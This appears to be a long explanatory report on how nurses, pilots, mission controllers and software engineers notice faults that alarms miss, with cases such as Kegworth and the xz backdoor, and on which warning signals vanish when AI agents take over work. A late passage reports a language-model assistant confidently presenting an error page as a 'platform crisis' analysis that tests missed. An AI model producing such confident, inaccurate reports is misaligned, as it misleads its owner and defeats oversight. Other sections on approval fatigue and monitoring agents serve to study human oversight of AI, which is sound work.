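The closest substitute for the caretaker's ear is a program that detects unusual machine sounds. Engineers can rarely train one on examples of every fault, because faults are rare and varied, so they usually train it on recordings of the machine running normally. The program learns what those recordings have in common, then scores each new one by how much it differs from them.

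DCASE, an annual sound-recognition competition, includes a task of this kind, in which entrants use recordings of normal operation to build detectors that pick out faults. Recent rounds have made the task more realistic. The final test uses kinds of machine that entrants could not tune their methods on in advance, and the running conditions or background noise can differ from those in most of the training recordings.

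Both changes matter in a real plant. A detector trained only on recordings of a pump at full speed may give the same pump a high anomaly score at half speed, although nothing is wrong. The caretaker allows for such differences, but a detector needs either recordings made at half speed or a separate reading of the pump's speed to do so. Good performance on familiar machines is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work in a plant it wasn't trained on.

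Even a detector that works in new conditions could give operators too many alarms, as happened at Milford Haven. Suppose a plant puts microphones on 1,000 machines and checks each one every hour, which makes 168,000 checks a week, and one machine a week develops a fault. If the detector wrongly flags only 1% of the checks on healthy machines, it will raise about 1,680 false alarms for every real fault. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will raise about 17, which a team of field operators could probably check.

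Waiting until a machine has sounded wrong for several hours would remove many of the false alarms, but the warning would come later. It would help much less with false alarms caused by something that lasts all day and affects many machines together, such as cold weather or a change in production. Those are the changes that plant workers are most likely to know about already.

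## What do pilots and flight controllers notice, and when do their senses mislead them?

Pilots still sit inside the machine they run, unlike control room operators, who no longer sense most of the noise, heat and smell of their plants. Pilots can smell burning, feel a new vibration through the floor and hear an engine's sound change. Ice on the wings can make the controls feel heavy or sluggish, though a pilot may miss this while the autopilot is flying. Pilots can also suspect a problem when a colleague stops answering.

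In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025), Rutten, Zon and Roelen review the emergencies an airliner might meet in cruise. They note that a burning smell or visible smoke may be the only sign of a fire. The pilot then has to look for the source by isolating part of the electrical or air conditioning system and checking whether the smell or smoke changes. Faults are hardest to detect when an instrument shows a wrong but believable value and no alert sounds. For example, false GPS signals can shift the displayed position without triggering a warning.

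### How an odd smell becomes a record

Flight data recorders don't record smells. A smell is documented only if the crew mention it and the cockpit voice recorder picks that up, or if someone writes it down. In the United States, crew members can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The system has collected more than 2 million voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others.

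Suppose a first officer smells hot plastic during a climb, the smell fades, and mechanics find nothing. The first officer can describe this to NASA in ordinary words. Two analysts screen each report within three working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If they see a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can investigate it. They also combine reports of the same event, so a flight attendant's account of the smell would join the first officer's. Reports that go into the public database keep the person's own narrative, without identifying details, and analysts add codes that make it searchable. NASA (2021) reported about 120 to 160 alerts and similar notices a year.

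Linda Connell, a former director of the system, told InvestigateWest that staff fully processed only 20% of reports, though that share may have changed since. For the rest, NASA keeps a broad classification. The first officer's report might be classified as a fumes event, with no mention that the smell was of hot plastic or that it faded.

People report partly because they trust NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can penalise pilots, so the law names NASA to receive the reports instead. Connell told the pilots' association AOPA that this helped to build trust. A person who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can also avoid a penalty if they meet conditions that NASA lists, including having had no violations in the previous five years.

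This protection probably draws more reports from people who may have broken a rule than from people who only noticed something odd. NASA also doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Like the interviews with neonatal nurses, the database is a good source for what people can notice, but it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio.

### Why pilots learn to distrust their bodies in cloud

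In clear air, a pilot can keep the wings level by looking at the horizon. In cloud, where the horizon isn't visible, the pilot may instead go by sensations from the inner ear and the pressure of the seat. These can be badly wrong, causing spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's position or motion.

Each inner ear has three looped, fluid-filled canals, set roughly at right angles to one another, with a soft flap across each. When the head starts to turn, the canal moves at once but the fluid lags and bends the flap, and nerve cells signal a rotation. If the head turns very slowly, the fluid nearly keeps up and the flap barely bends. Most people can't feel a roll slower than about two degrees per second.

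This produces a common illusion that pilots call the leans:

1. In cloud, the aircraft begins to roll left at one degree per second. The flap barely bends, and the pilot feels nothing.
2. After 20 seconds the left wing is 20 degrees low. In a balanced turn, gravity and the force of the turn together press the pilot straight down into the seat, only about 6% harder than in level flight. The pilot still feels upright.
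3. The pilot looks at the attitude indicator, an instrument with an artificial horizon, sees the bank and quickly rolls the wings level.
4. This roll is fast enough to bend the flap, so the pilot feels it. Having never felt the roll to the left, the pilot now feels tilted to the right, although the wings are level.
5. A pilot who trusts the feeling rolls left until it goes away, which puts the aircraft back into the original bank.

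A banked wing directs part of its lift sideways, so the aircraft begins to descend unless the pilot adds lift. A pilot who feels level may see the altitude falling and pull back on the controls. In a steep bank, pulling back mainly tightens the turn, and the aircraft can spiral into the ground.

Experience doesn't change how the fluid in the inner ear moves, so veteran pilots get the leans too. Skilled intuition needs cues that predict what is happening, but a pilot can feel the same sensation whether the wings are level or banked. Instructors therefore teach pilots to compare several instruments and follow them even while the false feeling persists.

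The rule applies only to a pilot's sense of which way is up, since a pilot who ignored every bodily sensation would also ignore smoke. Smell and vibration are more useful for detecting a problem than for identifying it, and that difference mattered greatly in a British accident in 1989.

### Kegworth

On the evening of 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 left London for Belfast with 126 people on board. It crashed beside a motorway near Kegworth, just short of East Midlands Airport, and 47 of them died. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) sets out the official investigation's findings.

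As the aircraft climbed through 28,300 feet, part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The airflow through the engine repeatedly broke down, shaking the aircraft, and a smell of burning reached the cockpit. No fire warning or other alert came on, but the pilots could tell from the shaking and the smell that something serious was wrong.

| Time after the shaking began | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | The commander switches off the autopilot and flies by hand |
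| 19 seconds | The commander orders the first officer to throttle back an engine, and the first officer chooses the right one |
| 2 min 7 s | The crew shut down the right engine, which is healthy |
| 7 min 23 s | The commander starts to review what happened, but a radio call interrupts |
| 14 min 58 s | The crew increase power on the left engine, and its vibration returns to the top of the scale |
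| 18 min 44 s | The left engine loses power at 900 feet |
| 19 min 38 s | The aircraft hits the ground |

When the commander asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer began to say "left" and then said "right". He could not remember afterwards what he had seen on the instruments. Trimble suggests that the first officer may have found the instruments hard to interpret, or looked during a six-second period when the left engine's readings were fairly stable.

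The commander later said he suspected the right engine because he thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, and that the cabin's air came mostly from that engine. This reasoning would have been fairly sound on other aircraft he had flown, but on this model the left engine also supplied some of the cabin's air. He had also smelled the fumes in the cockpit and did not yet know whether there was smoke in the cabin.

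Trimble doubts that the commander's theory had much influence in so few seconds, and thinks the commander more likely accepted the first officer's answer. This is plausible, because people often explain their own judgements poorly, but we can't tell from the recordings whether it is right.

The shaking stopped within two seconds of the crew throttling back the right engine. They had just disconnected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, and Trimble thinks this probably allowed the left engine to recover. It looked to the pilots as though they had found the fault. After they shut the engine down, the smell cleared too, which finally convinced the commander.

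Throttling back the right engine was a reasonable first step if the instruments gave no clear answer. The crew could then have restored its power and throttled back the left engine to compare the two. Instead, they took the first improvement as proof that the right engine was at fault. Trimble writes that only "an exceptional crew" would have questioned such an obvious link between their action and what followed.

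The pilots could have corrected their mistake by checking the instruments. The left engine's vibration gauge reached the top of its scale within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes. Neither pilot noticed the reading or felt the vibration, which was still obvious to many passengers. The gauge had a small illuminated pointer beside a larger number of the same colour, and no warning light. The pilots had learned about the new display in a one-day course that did not include a simulator fitted with it.

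The commander also knew that vibration gauges on older aircraft performed poorly. Knowing how instruments fail had helped the neonatal nurse who rejected a false blood sugar reading, but the commander's knowledge was out of date. Trimble recommended adding a signal to draw attention to a gauge showing maximum vibration.

### The fire that nobody mentioned

Many passengers, and three flight attendants at the back, saw flames or sparks coming from the left engine. When the commander asked, the head of the cabin crew told him there had been smoke in the cabin. The commander then told the passengers that the right engine had caused trouble and that he had shut it down.

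Many of the passengers who had seen the fire were puzzled by this, but none told the cabin crew. The three attendants later said they had not heard the commander say "right". They had more than 16 minutes to mention the flames between the shutdown and the left engine's failure.

Trimble was not surprised that no one spoke up. Passengers assume that they know less than the pilots, and some may have thought the commander had misspoken. The attendants had no reason to doubt that the pilots' instruments showed the fault. Cabin crew also know that interrupting pilots in an emergency can distract them, and airlines did not specifically train pilots and cabin crew to work together in such a case. Even so, Trimble concluded that any attendant who saw the fire could have prevented the accident by telling the pilots.

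One possible remedy was an outside camera, which engineers were already testing. It would have shown the pilots the flames, but they would still have had to look at the screen.

### Listening to other teams

NASA's mission controllers also shared knowledge between teams by listening to each other on voice loops, audio channels that many people can hear at once through headsets. *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, 1999) is based on over 130 hours of observing these controllers during parts of four shuttle missions and 27 training simulations.

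About 16 controllers sat in the main room, each responsible for one area, such as the electrical or mechanical systems, with specialists supporting them from other rooms. A controller usually listened to at least four voice loops at once. One carried reports to the flight director, one carried conversation with the astronauts, and the others connected the controller to their specialists and to related teams. Controllers could speak on only one loop at a time, and they turned up the volume on the important ones.

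During one simulation, the controller for mechanical systems saw an abrupt change in her data. She discussed it with her specialists and warned a related team, while listening for signs that the astronauts or other controllers had noticed anything strange. Then she overheard the electrical controller tell the flight director that a power line had failed, which explained her readings and kept her from looking for a fault in her own equipment.

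During the launch of space shuttle mission STS-76, the mechanical controller announced a hydraulic leak. Many other controllers immediately tuned in to the voice loop where that team was discussing it. They heard a proposal to cut the mission from seven days to three, and could start working out the effect on their own systems before the flight director asked.

Sharing every team's screens would not have replaced hearing the teams talk, because a screen shows falling fluid levels and pressures, while a controller who understands them says "hydraulic leak". Controllers can also learn from the amount of talk, since a fault that spreads makes several teams busier at once. Patterson and colleagues quote research on aircraft carriers which found that experienced crew mostly "monitor for deviations" rather than follow all the chatter. The cruiser commander who doubted the missile report in 1991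 used the same skill when he noticed that the other ships were silent. If an AI agent works without talking, its colleagues can't learn about its work by overhearing it.

The study shows how controllers used the loops, but it doesn't compare them with teams that lacked loops or count the faults the controllers missed. There is also some evidence against overhearing. Pilots on a shared radio frequency hear air traffic control talking to other aircraft. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1995 study which found that this adds little to pilots' awareness in cruise, and a 2005 study suggesting that it may interfere with mental work. Shuttle systems depended heavily on one another, so controllers probably had more to gain from listening than a pilot cruising far from other traffic.

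Someone who hears an error must also report it before it can be corrected. The passengers at Kegworth heard the commander name the wrong engine, but no one told the pilots. In mission control, only certain people could speak to the flight director, but a specialist who heard a mistake had an open line to one of them and knew that reporting it was part of the job.

### What a second pilot adds

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Rutten and colleagues to find out whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. They surveyed pilots, interviewed people in the industry and ran two sets of simulator experiments.

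They concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that the arrangement was equally safe, which is a weaker finding than showing that it is more dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, but the study does identify what such systems would have to replace.

Pilots can notice when a colleague is unwell. They can see the colleague's eyes closing, skin changing colour or hands making illogical inputs, and can then ask a question. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect it, with a range of 30 seconds to 4 minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that covers all the forms incapacitation can take. A program could look for illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot may have nothing to do for long stretches of the cruise, so a lack of inputs is weak evidence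 of incapacitation.

Flight attendants could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but if a pilot collapsed at a random moment, they would take seven and a half minutes on average to find out. They might also miss subtler problems. Fatigue makes prompt detection more important. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

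The second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. This is a single case, though, and in another test crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. But few crews took part in that test, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

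Both pilots in the Kegworth crash took the wrong engine to be the faulty one. A second opinion is most useful when the second person examines the evidence independently. Suppose each pilot would misidentify the engine in one emergency out of 100. If they judge independently, both will be wrong in one out of 10,000, but if one accepts the other's answer, both will be wrong in one out of 100.

EASA accepted that cockpit technology must develop further before it considers flights with one pilot at the controls. Even before the final report, the agency had postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). In the United States, the FAA withdrew permission for single-pilot flights in certain Cessna Citation business jets, which are much smaller than airliners, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the earlier rules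 (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

EASA now plans to develop and test new cockpit systems on flights that still have two pilots. It hopes these systems will eventually include monitors for alertness and incapacitation. Testing the monitors on two-pilot flights would let researchers compare how quickly a monitor and a colleague in the next seat detect that a pilot is in trouble.

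## What do software engineers notice that dashboards miss?

Software engineers can't observe a running program directly, the way a nurse sees mottled skin or a field operator smells a leak. They know it through logs, typed commands and dashboards, which display graphs of a system's metrics. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, a report on a 2017 workshop about software failures, describes a line with people above it and machinery below. Engineers interact with the machinery only through screens, keyboards and similar tools, so they have to infer what happens below the line.

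Nearly everything a software engineer perceives is already digital, so a computer could store and check it. If experienced people noticed more than instruments only because of their senses, engineers would add little to a good set of alarms.

### How Andres Freund found the xz backdoor

On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund, a developer of the Postgres database, told a public mailing list that someone had hidden malicious code in xz, a compression package used on Linux computers. The code was a backdoor, a secret way into a computer, and it interfered with sshd, the program that lets people log in over a network.

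Freund, who is not a security researcher, was running small speed tests, not looking for an attack, when he noticed that sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time. He had wanted as little other activity on the computer as possible, because it would disturb the timings. The logins sshd was handling, probably automated break-in attempts, failed immediately because the usernames were wrong, so they should have taken very little work. He described this in a comment on the news site LWN, posted as andresfreund under *A backdoor in xz* (2024).

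Freund then ran a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. Much of the time was going to liblzma, the compression library in xz, but the profiler could not identify the function responsible. That made him suspicious, and he remembered that valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, had printed an odd warning during his automated Postgres tests a few weeks earlier, after some package updates.

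In the announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund reports that a refused login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. The slow step was apparently a search through memory for function names. The hidden code was searching for a function that sshd uses to check a user's key, so that it could replace it.

Freund was struck that a program with almost nothing to do was busy. His comment says he never noticed a delay when logging in, although people often tell this as the story of a slow login. The valgrind complaint had been in his test results for weeks, but he recognized it as a clue only once he was suspicious, much as the experienced neonatal nurse found most of the baby's other signs after one glance had worried her. He was also watching for small disturbances that day and might have ignored them on another.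 He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

### Why no alarm went off

All of these facts were measurable, and valgrind had already reported one of them. Freund doesn't discuss why no alarm caught the backdoor.

Most people wouldn't call a 0.8-second login slow. An alarm strict enough to catch it would also go off whenever the computer or the network was busy. Heavy processor use by sshd is normal on a server with thousands of users, and is strange only to someone who knows that the logins are failing at the first step. The valgrind errors came closest to an alarm, but memory checkers also report errors in harmless code. The attacker tried to remove the errors in the next version of xz and discussed these "fixes" openly on mailing lists.

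A test that timed a refused login before and after every package update would have shown the time nearly tripling, but few people would think to test logins after an update to compression software. The login software, sshd, doesn't use the compression library, liblzma, directly. Debian, the version of Linux Freund was using, and several other versions add a feature to sshd that also loads the library.

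Even that test could have missed the backdoor, because the hidden code stayed inactive in an ordinary terminal session and could detect some debugging tools. When Freund first started sshd by hand, the slowdown disappeared.

The data existed or could have been easily measured, but only a person had the expectation that made them look strange. An alarm is an expectation that someone has written down in advance. Engineers already knew which comparison the Texas City control system lacked, but nobody could have known to compare login times, a compression library and a database test until someone had a suspicion that connected them. A program, including an AI agent on call, could have taken all of Freund's measurements if it had had a reason to.

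This is one famous success, and like the nurses' stories it can't tell us how often such a suspicion is right.

### Healthy to the alarm, broken to the customer

The backdoor slowed sshd without stopping it. Partial faults are common in large computer systems, and in 2017 Huang and colleagues named the troublesome ones gray failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises their definition as a partial failure that is visible from some parts of the system and invisible from others. Many systems send each server a small automatic request, called a health check, to find out whether it responds. A server with a faulty processor core or overloaded memory can pass this check while its users face long delays.

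Averages can hide a gray failure too. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a real alarm from Microsoft that goes off when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. Suppose an online shop with the same limit has 50 servers, each handling 2,000 requests an hour, and a normal request takes 0.2 seconds. One server then loses its connection to the database. It still passes the health check, but it answers every customer with an error page after 0.01 seconds.

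The shop now has 2,000 failures in 100,000 requests, or 2%, which is half the limit. Error pages are quick to send, so the average response time falls from 0.2 to 0.196 seconds, and the shop looks slightly faster on the dashboard. If the shop keeps each customer on the same server, one customer in 50 can't buy anything.

A separate graph for each server would expose this fault immediately. But the next one might affect only one type of page in one web browser. To catch that, the shop could draw a graph for every combination of 50 servers, 20 types of page and 10 browsers, which makes 10,000 graphs with about ten requests an hour on each. If one request in 1,000 fails for some harmless reason, there will be about 100 such failures an hour, nearly all on different graphs. One failure in ten requests is 10%, well over the limit, so the shop would get about 100 false alarms an hour.

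A longer time window or a higher limit would cut the false alarms but also miss more small faults. Engineers have to decide which averages to break down, and they base that on what they expect to go wrong.

Some gray failures don't appear in the usual counts at any level of detail. According to *SpraySense* (2026), a faulty optical link or a corrupted buffer can lose traffic without the loss showing in the switches' counters. *SpraySense* proposes to detect such faults automatically in networks that spread traffic over many routes, by looking for discrepancies between the routes. Software can therefore catch a gray failure once someone has worked out which comparison would reveal it.

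### Eight engineers and a closed shop

John Allspaw's master's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (2015), studied how engineers make sense of a fault while it is happening. It examined one outage at the online marketplace Etsy on 4 December 2014, during the Christmas shopping season, which five infrastructure engineers and three product engineers dealt with. According to a summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), Allspaw combined their chat messages with records of the graphs they had opened, the alerts that had gone off and the code they had changed. He then used these records to prompt the engineers' memories in interviews. This makes the account more reliable than the interviews with neonatal nurses, which relied on memory alone.

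At 1:06 pm, people began reporting that Etsy's homepage was showing every customer the same popular items instead of personalized ones. The page still loaded, so a simple check that it was up would have passed. At 1:18 the engineers noticed that requests for the page's sidebar data had become much slower. By 1:32 they had traced the errors to requests about a single shop, which had closed. At 1:36 they found that a post on Etsy's blog linked to that shop, and the sidebar displayed recent blog posts.

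Etsy's software normally kept a copy of such data to avoid fetching it again, but it didn't keep copies of errors, so every homepage view sent a new request for a shop that no longer existed. The engineers unpublished the post and had the sidebar running again, without the blog section, by about 2:15.

They considered five explanations along the way, and after proposing each one they looked for data that would confirm or refute it. Allspaw identified four rules of thumb in their work:

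- Check first whether the trouble began with a recent change to the software.
- If it didn't, widen the search to anything that might have contributed.
- Choose the explanation that comes to mind most easily, because the symptoms resemble a recent problem or a memorably difficult one.
- When changing code to fix the problem, trust a colleague's review more than automated tests.

The third rule is recognition, as Kahneman and Klein describe it, and the familiar explanation can be wrong. At Etsy, the engineers spent about 12 minutes suspecting the part of the page that featured a shop before they turned to the blog. The mistake did little harm because they kept checking, but we can't tell from one outage how often the rule seriously misleads engineers.

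### Every engineer has a different picture of the system

About 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University attended the workshop behind the STELLA report, held in New York in March 2017. Each of the three companies presented one incident it had already analysed and took questions from the other teams. The companies chose their own cases, and in all three the engineers had stopped or limited the damage, so the workshop didn't cover incidents where engineers failed to do so.

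In one case, a system of several servers was extremely slow to start. Even listing the files in a folder took minutes. The main server and the network looked normal. The engineers switched to a backup server, which seemed to help until it slowed down too. They eventually found that a downstream program that processed log messages had stalled, and messages were backing up behind it. The company had installed a tool that recorded every command its engineers typed, so each command had to wait while the tool tried and failed to write to the log.

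The log was therefore causing the problem it should have helped to explain. The engineers noticed the delay as they typed, which is about as close as software engineers come to hearing that a pump sounds wrong.

In another case, a service for building and testing software kept stalling. The team suspected a message server that an outside company ran for them. The control panel showed the server as healthy, and the company assured them it was. But the team had seen errors in their own logs and knew the company had recently had a capacity problem in the same data centre, so they moved to a new message server, and the trouble stopped. This was very probably a gray failure, and the team rejected a reassuring reading much as the neonatal nurse rejected her test strips.

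In the third case, a change meant for one test server set off an update that put a faulty version of the Apache web server on several hundred machines. The engineers had believed that setting up a single server couldn't affect the others. The site stayed up because a few machines had a broken automatic updater and kept the old version. Some monitoring tools also depended on Apache and failed with it.

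SNAFUcatchers conclude that each engineer works from a mental picture of the system that is incomplete, partly wrong and different from everyone else's. The picture also goes out of date as colleagues change the software. Engineers commonly reacted to these incidents by saying, "I didn't know that it worked this way." According to *dear researchers* (2026), a post on a blog about software failures, one reason is that different teams own different parts of a modern system, so nobody understands the whole, but faults spread across those boundaries.

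An observation can therefore seem strange to one engineer and normal to another, and either may be right. SNAFUcatchers write that when a system surprises engineers, the most common reason is a flaw in their understanding of it. The surprise may mean that something has broken, or only that a colleague changed something last month. Readings also vary constantly, as in the Canadian nuclear plants, so it can be hard to tell whether anything is wrong. Combining several people's understanding of the system helps, which may be why engineers gather in a chat channel during an outage.

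### How often alarms find the fault first

Large cloud companies rely on alarms to detect most faults. Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, looked at 306 Microsoft services in 2022 and found that automatic alarms detected 96.7% of recorded incidents. Incidents that engineers reported took about 10 times as long to detect as those the alarms caught, and incidents that customers reported took nearly 11 times as long.

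People mostly reported faults that the alarms had missed, which were presumably the harder cases, so they wouldn't necessarily be ten times slower to notice the same faults. The 96.7% figure also makes the alarms look better than they are. An alarm creates an incident record automatically, even if nobody looks into it, and at some services engineers ignored a large share of these records. A person who spots something odd and quietly fixes it may leave no record. Faults that nobody notices aren't counted either, and *FailureAtlas* (2026) argues that incident records under-represent failures in which a service reports success but gives a wrong result.

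Alarms do less well on severe incidents. In *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), Ghosh and colleagues studied 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. According to Satarin's slides on the study (2023), automatic detection worked in 52% of cases and fell short in about 36%, with the rest unclear.

Chen and colleagues compared Microsoft's generative AI services with its other cloud services from 2020 to early 2024. The false alarm rate here is the share of reports that turned out to be wrong.

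| | Incidents that people reported | False alarms from people | False alarms from automatic detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services | 38.3% | 6.6% | 11.0% |
| Other cloud services | 13.7% | 4.8% | 3.8% |

Automatic detection was slightly more accurate than people on the established services and clearly less accurate on the new ones. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had often adapted their alarms from other kinds of service. AI services also fail in ways that standard metrics don't cover. For example, a worn-out processor can make a model produce gibberish. The service will deliver it without an error, but a customer who reads it will know at once that something is wrong.

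Most of these human reports describe a failure that has already happened, such as a customer being unable to log in, rather than unease in the sense used for nurses. That is why so few of the reports are wrong. None of these studies asked engineers to write down their worries before an incident, as the Mayo Clinic asked its nurses to do, so the likelihood ratio for engineers' hunches is unknown.

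Ganatra and colleagues classified 579 repairs that Microsoft engineers had made to their alarms and related tools after serious incidents. The most common gap, found in 40% of the repairs, was that the necessary metrics existed but nobody had set an alarm for that situation. As in the xz case, nobody had expected to need those numbers. In another 18% the data were missing or inadequate, and in 13% the alarm rules were faulty. Nearly half of the new alarms covered behaviour specific to a single service, which only someone who knew that service well would think to check.

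In many cases, an alarm had also gone off for a minor problem before a major outage, but the engineer on duty had no guide explaining what the alarm meant and did not act on it.

### Turning an expectation into a check

Engineers mostly add alarms after a failure. *X-lifecycle Learning for Cloud Incident Management using LLMs* (2024) describes engineers as relying on trial and error and "tribal knowledge". This method protects a system well against a repeat of the last failure but poorly against a new one, and one small study measured the difference.

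*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant, built on language models, that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner daily summaries. Over eight weeks Wu, the owner, documented 22 failures that automated checks had missed at the time. In one, the software saved an error page instead of source material. A language model then turned the page into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" and sent it out as a normal report, and more than 4,000 automated tests failed to detect the problem.

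A person reading the output as an ordinary user caught about 70% of these failures, for example by noticing that a summary looked shallow. Wu included only failures that had already slipped past the software, so this figure doesn't show that people are better than software at catching failures in general. Wu reviewed 15 of the failures and found that the checks had prevented none the first time but would have blocked 87% from happening again.

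In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) then tried to automate a human reader's checks with five fixed rules based on past failures, such as flagging error codes in the text of a summary. On stored examples, the rules caught all six failures of known kinds but none of the four failures of a new kind, and they raised no false alarms on four sound outputs. Of the 24 incidents on file by then, 16 had left nothing in the output for such a program to read, for example because a job had never started.

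A language model was supposed to judge each suspicious summary, but to save money it was given only the ones that a rule had flagged, so it would never have received an unfamiliar kind of failure. The program flagged nothing in 12 days of live use, so its accuracy in practice is unknown. Wu still sets aside half an hour a week for a person to read the output.

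## Which warning signals disappear when an AI agent takes over the work?

People who do a job themselves notice many things that nobody asked them to look for, and some of those observations stop when an AI agent takes over. For example, anyone writing Wu's daily summaries by hand would have noticed an error page among the sources.

The table sorts these signals into six kinds. The studies of people don't compare a ward or control room before and after an agent took over, so the entries about agents are mostly inference.

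| Signal | Evidence from people | When an agent takes over | Possible replacement | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensations that never become data | Nurses see mottled skin; pilots smell burning | Lost, except in software, where there is little to lose | Cameras, microphones, or a person who still walks round | Value measured for nurses; loss inferred |
| Things seen by chance during the job | A field operator found a leaking tank; Freund found the xz backdoor | Weakened | Many routine comparisons, and permission to follow up oddities outside the task | Inferred from single cases |
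| Traces of worry in how people work and write | Worried nurses chart more, which CONCERN detects | Lost if nobody charts | Unusual patterns in the agent's own checks | Measured for nurses; loss inferred |
| Talk that colleagues overhear | Shuttle controllers listened to one another on voice loops | Weakened | Short messages from the agent in a shared channel | Observed in people; loss inferred |
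| Hesitation or refusal before a drastic step | A reactor operator stopped raising the power when a reading swung | Weakened | Limits on what the agent may do, and pauses for approval | Inferred from single cases |
| Skill of the people who remain | Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI after they began using it | Possibly weakened | Regular hands-on work and simulators | Measured, with conflicting results |

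Losing sensations matters most in hospitals and industrial plants. On the Dutch surgical wards, nurses' observations and worry improved the predictions made from vital signs. An agent with only the vital signs would miss that improvement. An agent that replaces a software engineer loses almost no sensations, because the engineer already worked from a screen.

Chance discoveries are harder to judge. An agent running Freund's speed tests could have read the same processor figures, but it might not have investigated a login program when its task was to time a database. The next section covers tests of whether agents notice unexpected problems like this. People may also show a model only part of the data to save money, as Wu did with the model that judged summaries.

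### What an agent adds

Engineers set alarm limits high because each alarm may wake someone up. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), software engineer Boris Tane argues that this reason disappears once an agent answers the alarms. He is building a company around the idea, and wants agents to read every log line and follow up signs too weak to justify calling a person, such as a queue slightly off its weekly pattern or an error rate that is "fine but different".

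This gain covers some of what experienced people notice. An agent does not tire, so even at four in the morning it could look into minor alarms like those Microsoft's engineers did not act on before some major outages.

An agent could also record everything it looked at, including the oddities it judged harmless. Nurses and engineers rarely write those down, so the likelihood ratio of an engineer's hunch is unknown. If an agent rated its suspicion every hour, before anyone knew the outcome, those ratings would provide the data needed to calculate a likelihood ratio for its suspicions.

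But checks that take an agent little effort can still use up engineers' time. Suppose an agent examines 10,000 weak signals a week, five of which come before faults. It reports four of those five and correctly dismisses 99% of the rest. Engineers then receive about 104 reports, only four of which point to faults. If the agent dismisses 99.9% of the harmless signals, they receive about 14, which a team could manage. The benefit therefore depends on both how many signals the agent reads and how well it judges them.

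### Signals that people send without meaning to

CONCERN works because nurses check some patients more than others, a pattern that disappears if an agent reads every measurement once a minute. If an agent chooses what to investigate, its effort may still vary in an informative way. A monitor could flag a fault on which the agent ran 40 commands instead of the usual five. But the agent might have run the extra commands because it misread the first result, so someone would have to test whether the pattern predicts trouble.

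Overheard talk is easier to replace, at least in part. Tane suggests that teams have the agent post its assessment of each alert to their chat channel before any engineer looks at the alert, and colleagues on other teams could read these posts. But the shuttle controllers could listen while looking at something else, and they learned from a sudden increase in talk as well as from the words. A channel where an agent writes at length about every alert would be hard to follow that way. Short posts, with longer ones only when something has changed, would work more like overheard talk.

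### Asking permission too often

When a nurse withholds a scheduled dose or an operator stops raising a reactor's power, the pause gives colleagues time to ask why. When an AI agent does the work, the usual substitute for that pause is to make the agent ask for approval before it acts.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people approve one request after another and stop paying close attention. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents also take shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

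A person's hesitation is informative partly because it is rare. If an agent asks permission before every step, its requests don't help the operator distinguish dangerous steps from safe ones. To be useful, the requests would have to come more often when a step is risky or the agent has found something that doesn't fit. A crude version, which would be fairly easy to build, is an agent that asks only before steps that nobody can undo.

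Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding obstacles at important points to make people stop and think, and rotating the people who supervise. They also warn that developers may train later agents on people's responses, so a careless approval could teach an agent that a bad action was acceptable. Their position paper draws on studies of many kinds of automation but doesn't test these remedies on agents.

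### Why the people who remain may get worse

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. In a plant, that usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that people used to maintain by doing the work the machine now does.

Some of these are control skills. An experienced operator changes a temperature with a few small adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to the new level. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes the temperature swing around the target. Operators who have only watched for years may do the same, and then they can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own clumsy control.

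People also lose knowledge they don't use. Bainbridge writes that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and Kahneman and Klein later made a similar point about intuition. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would never have those skills.

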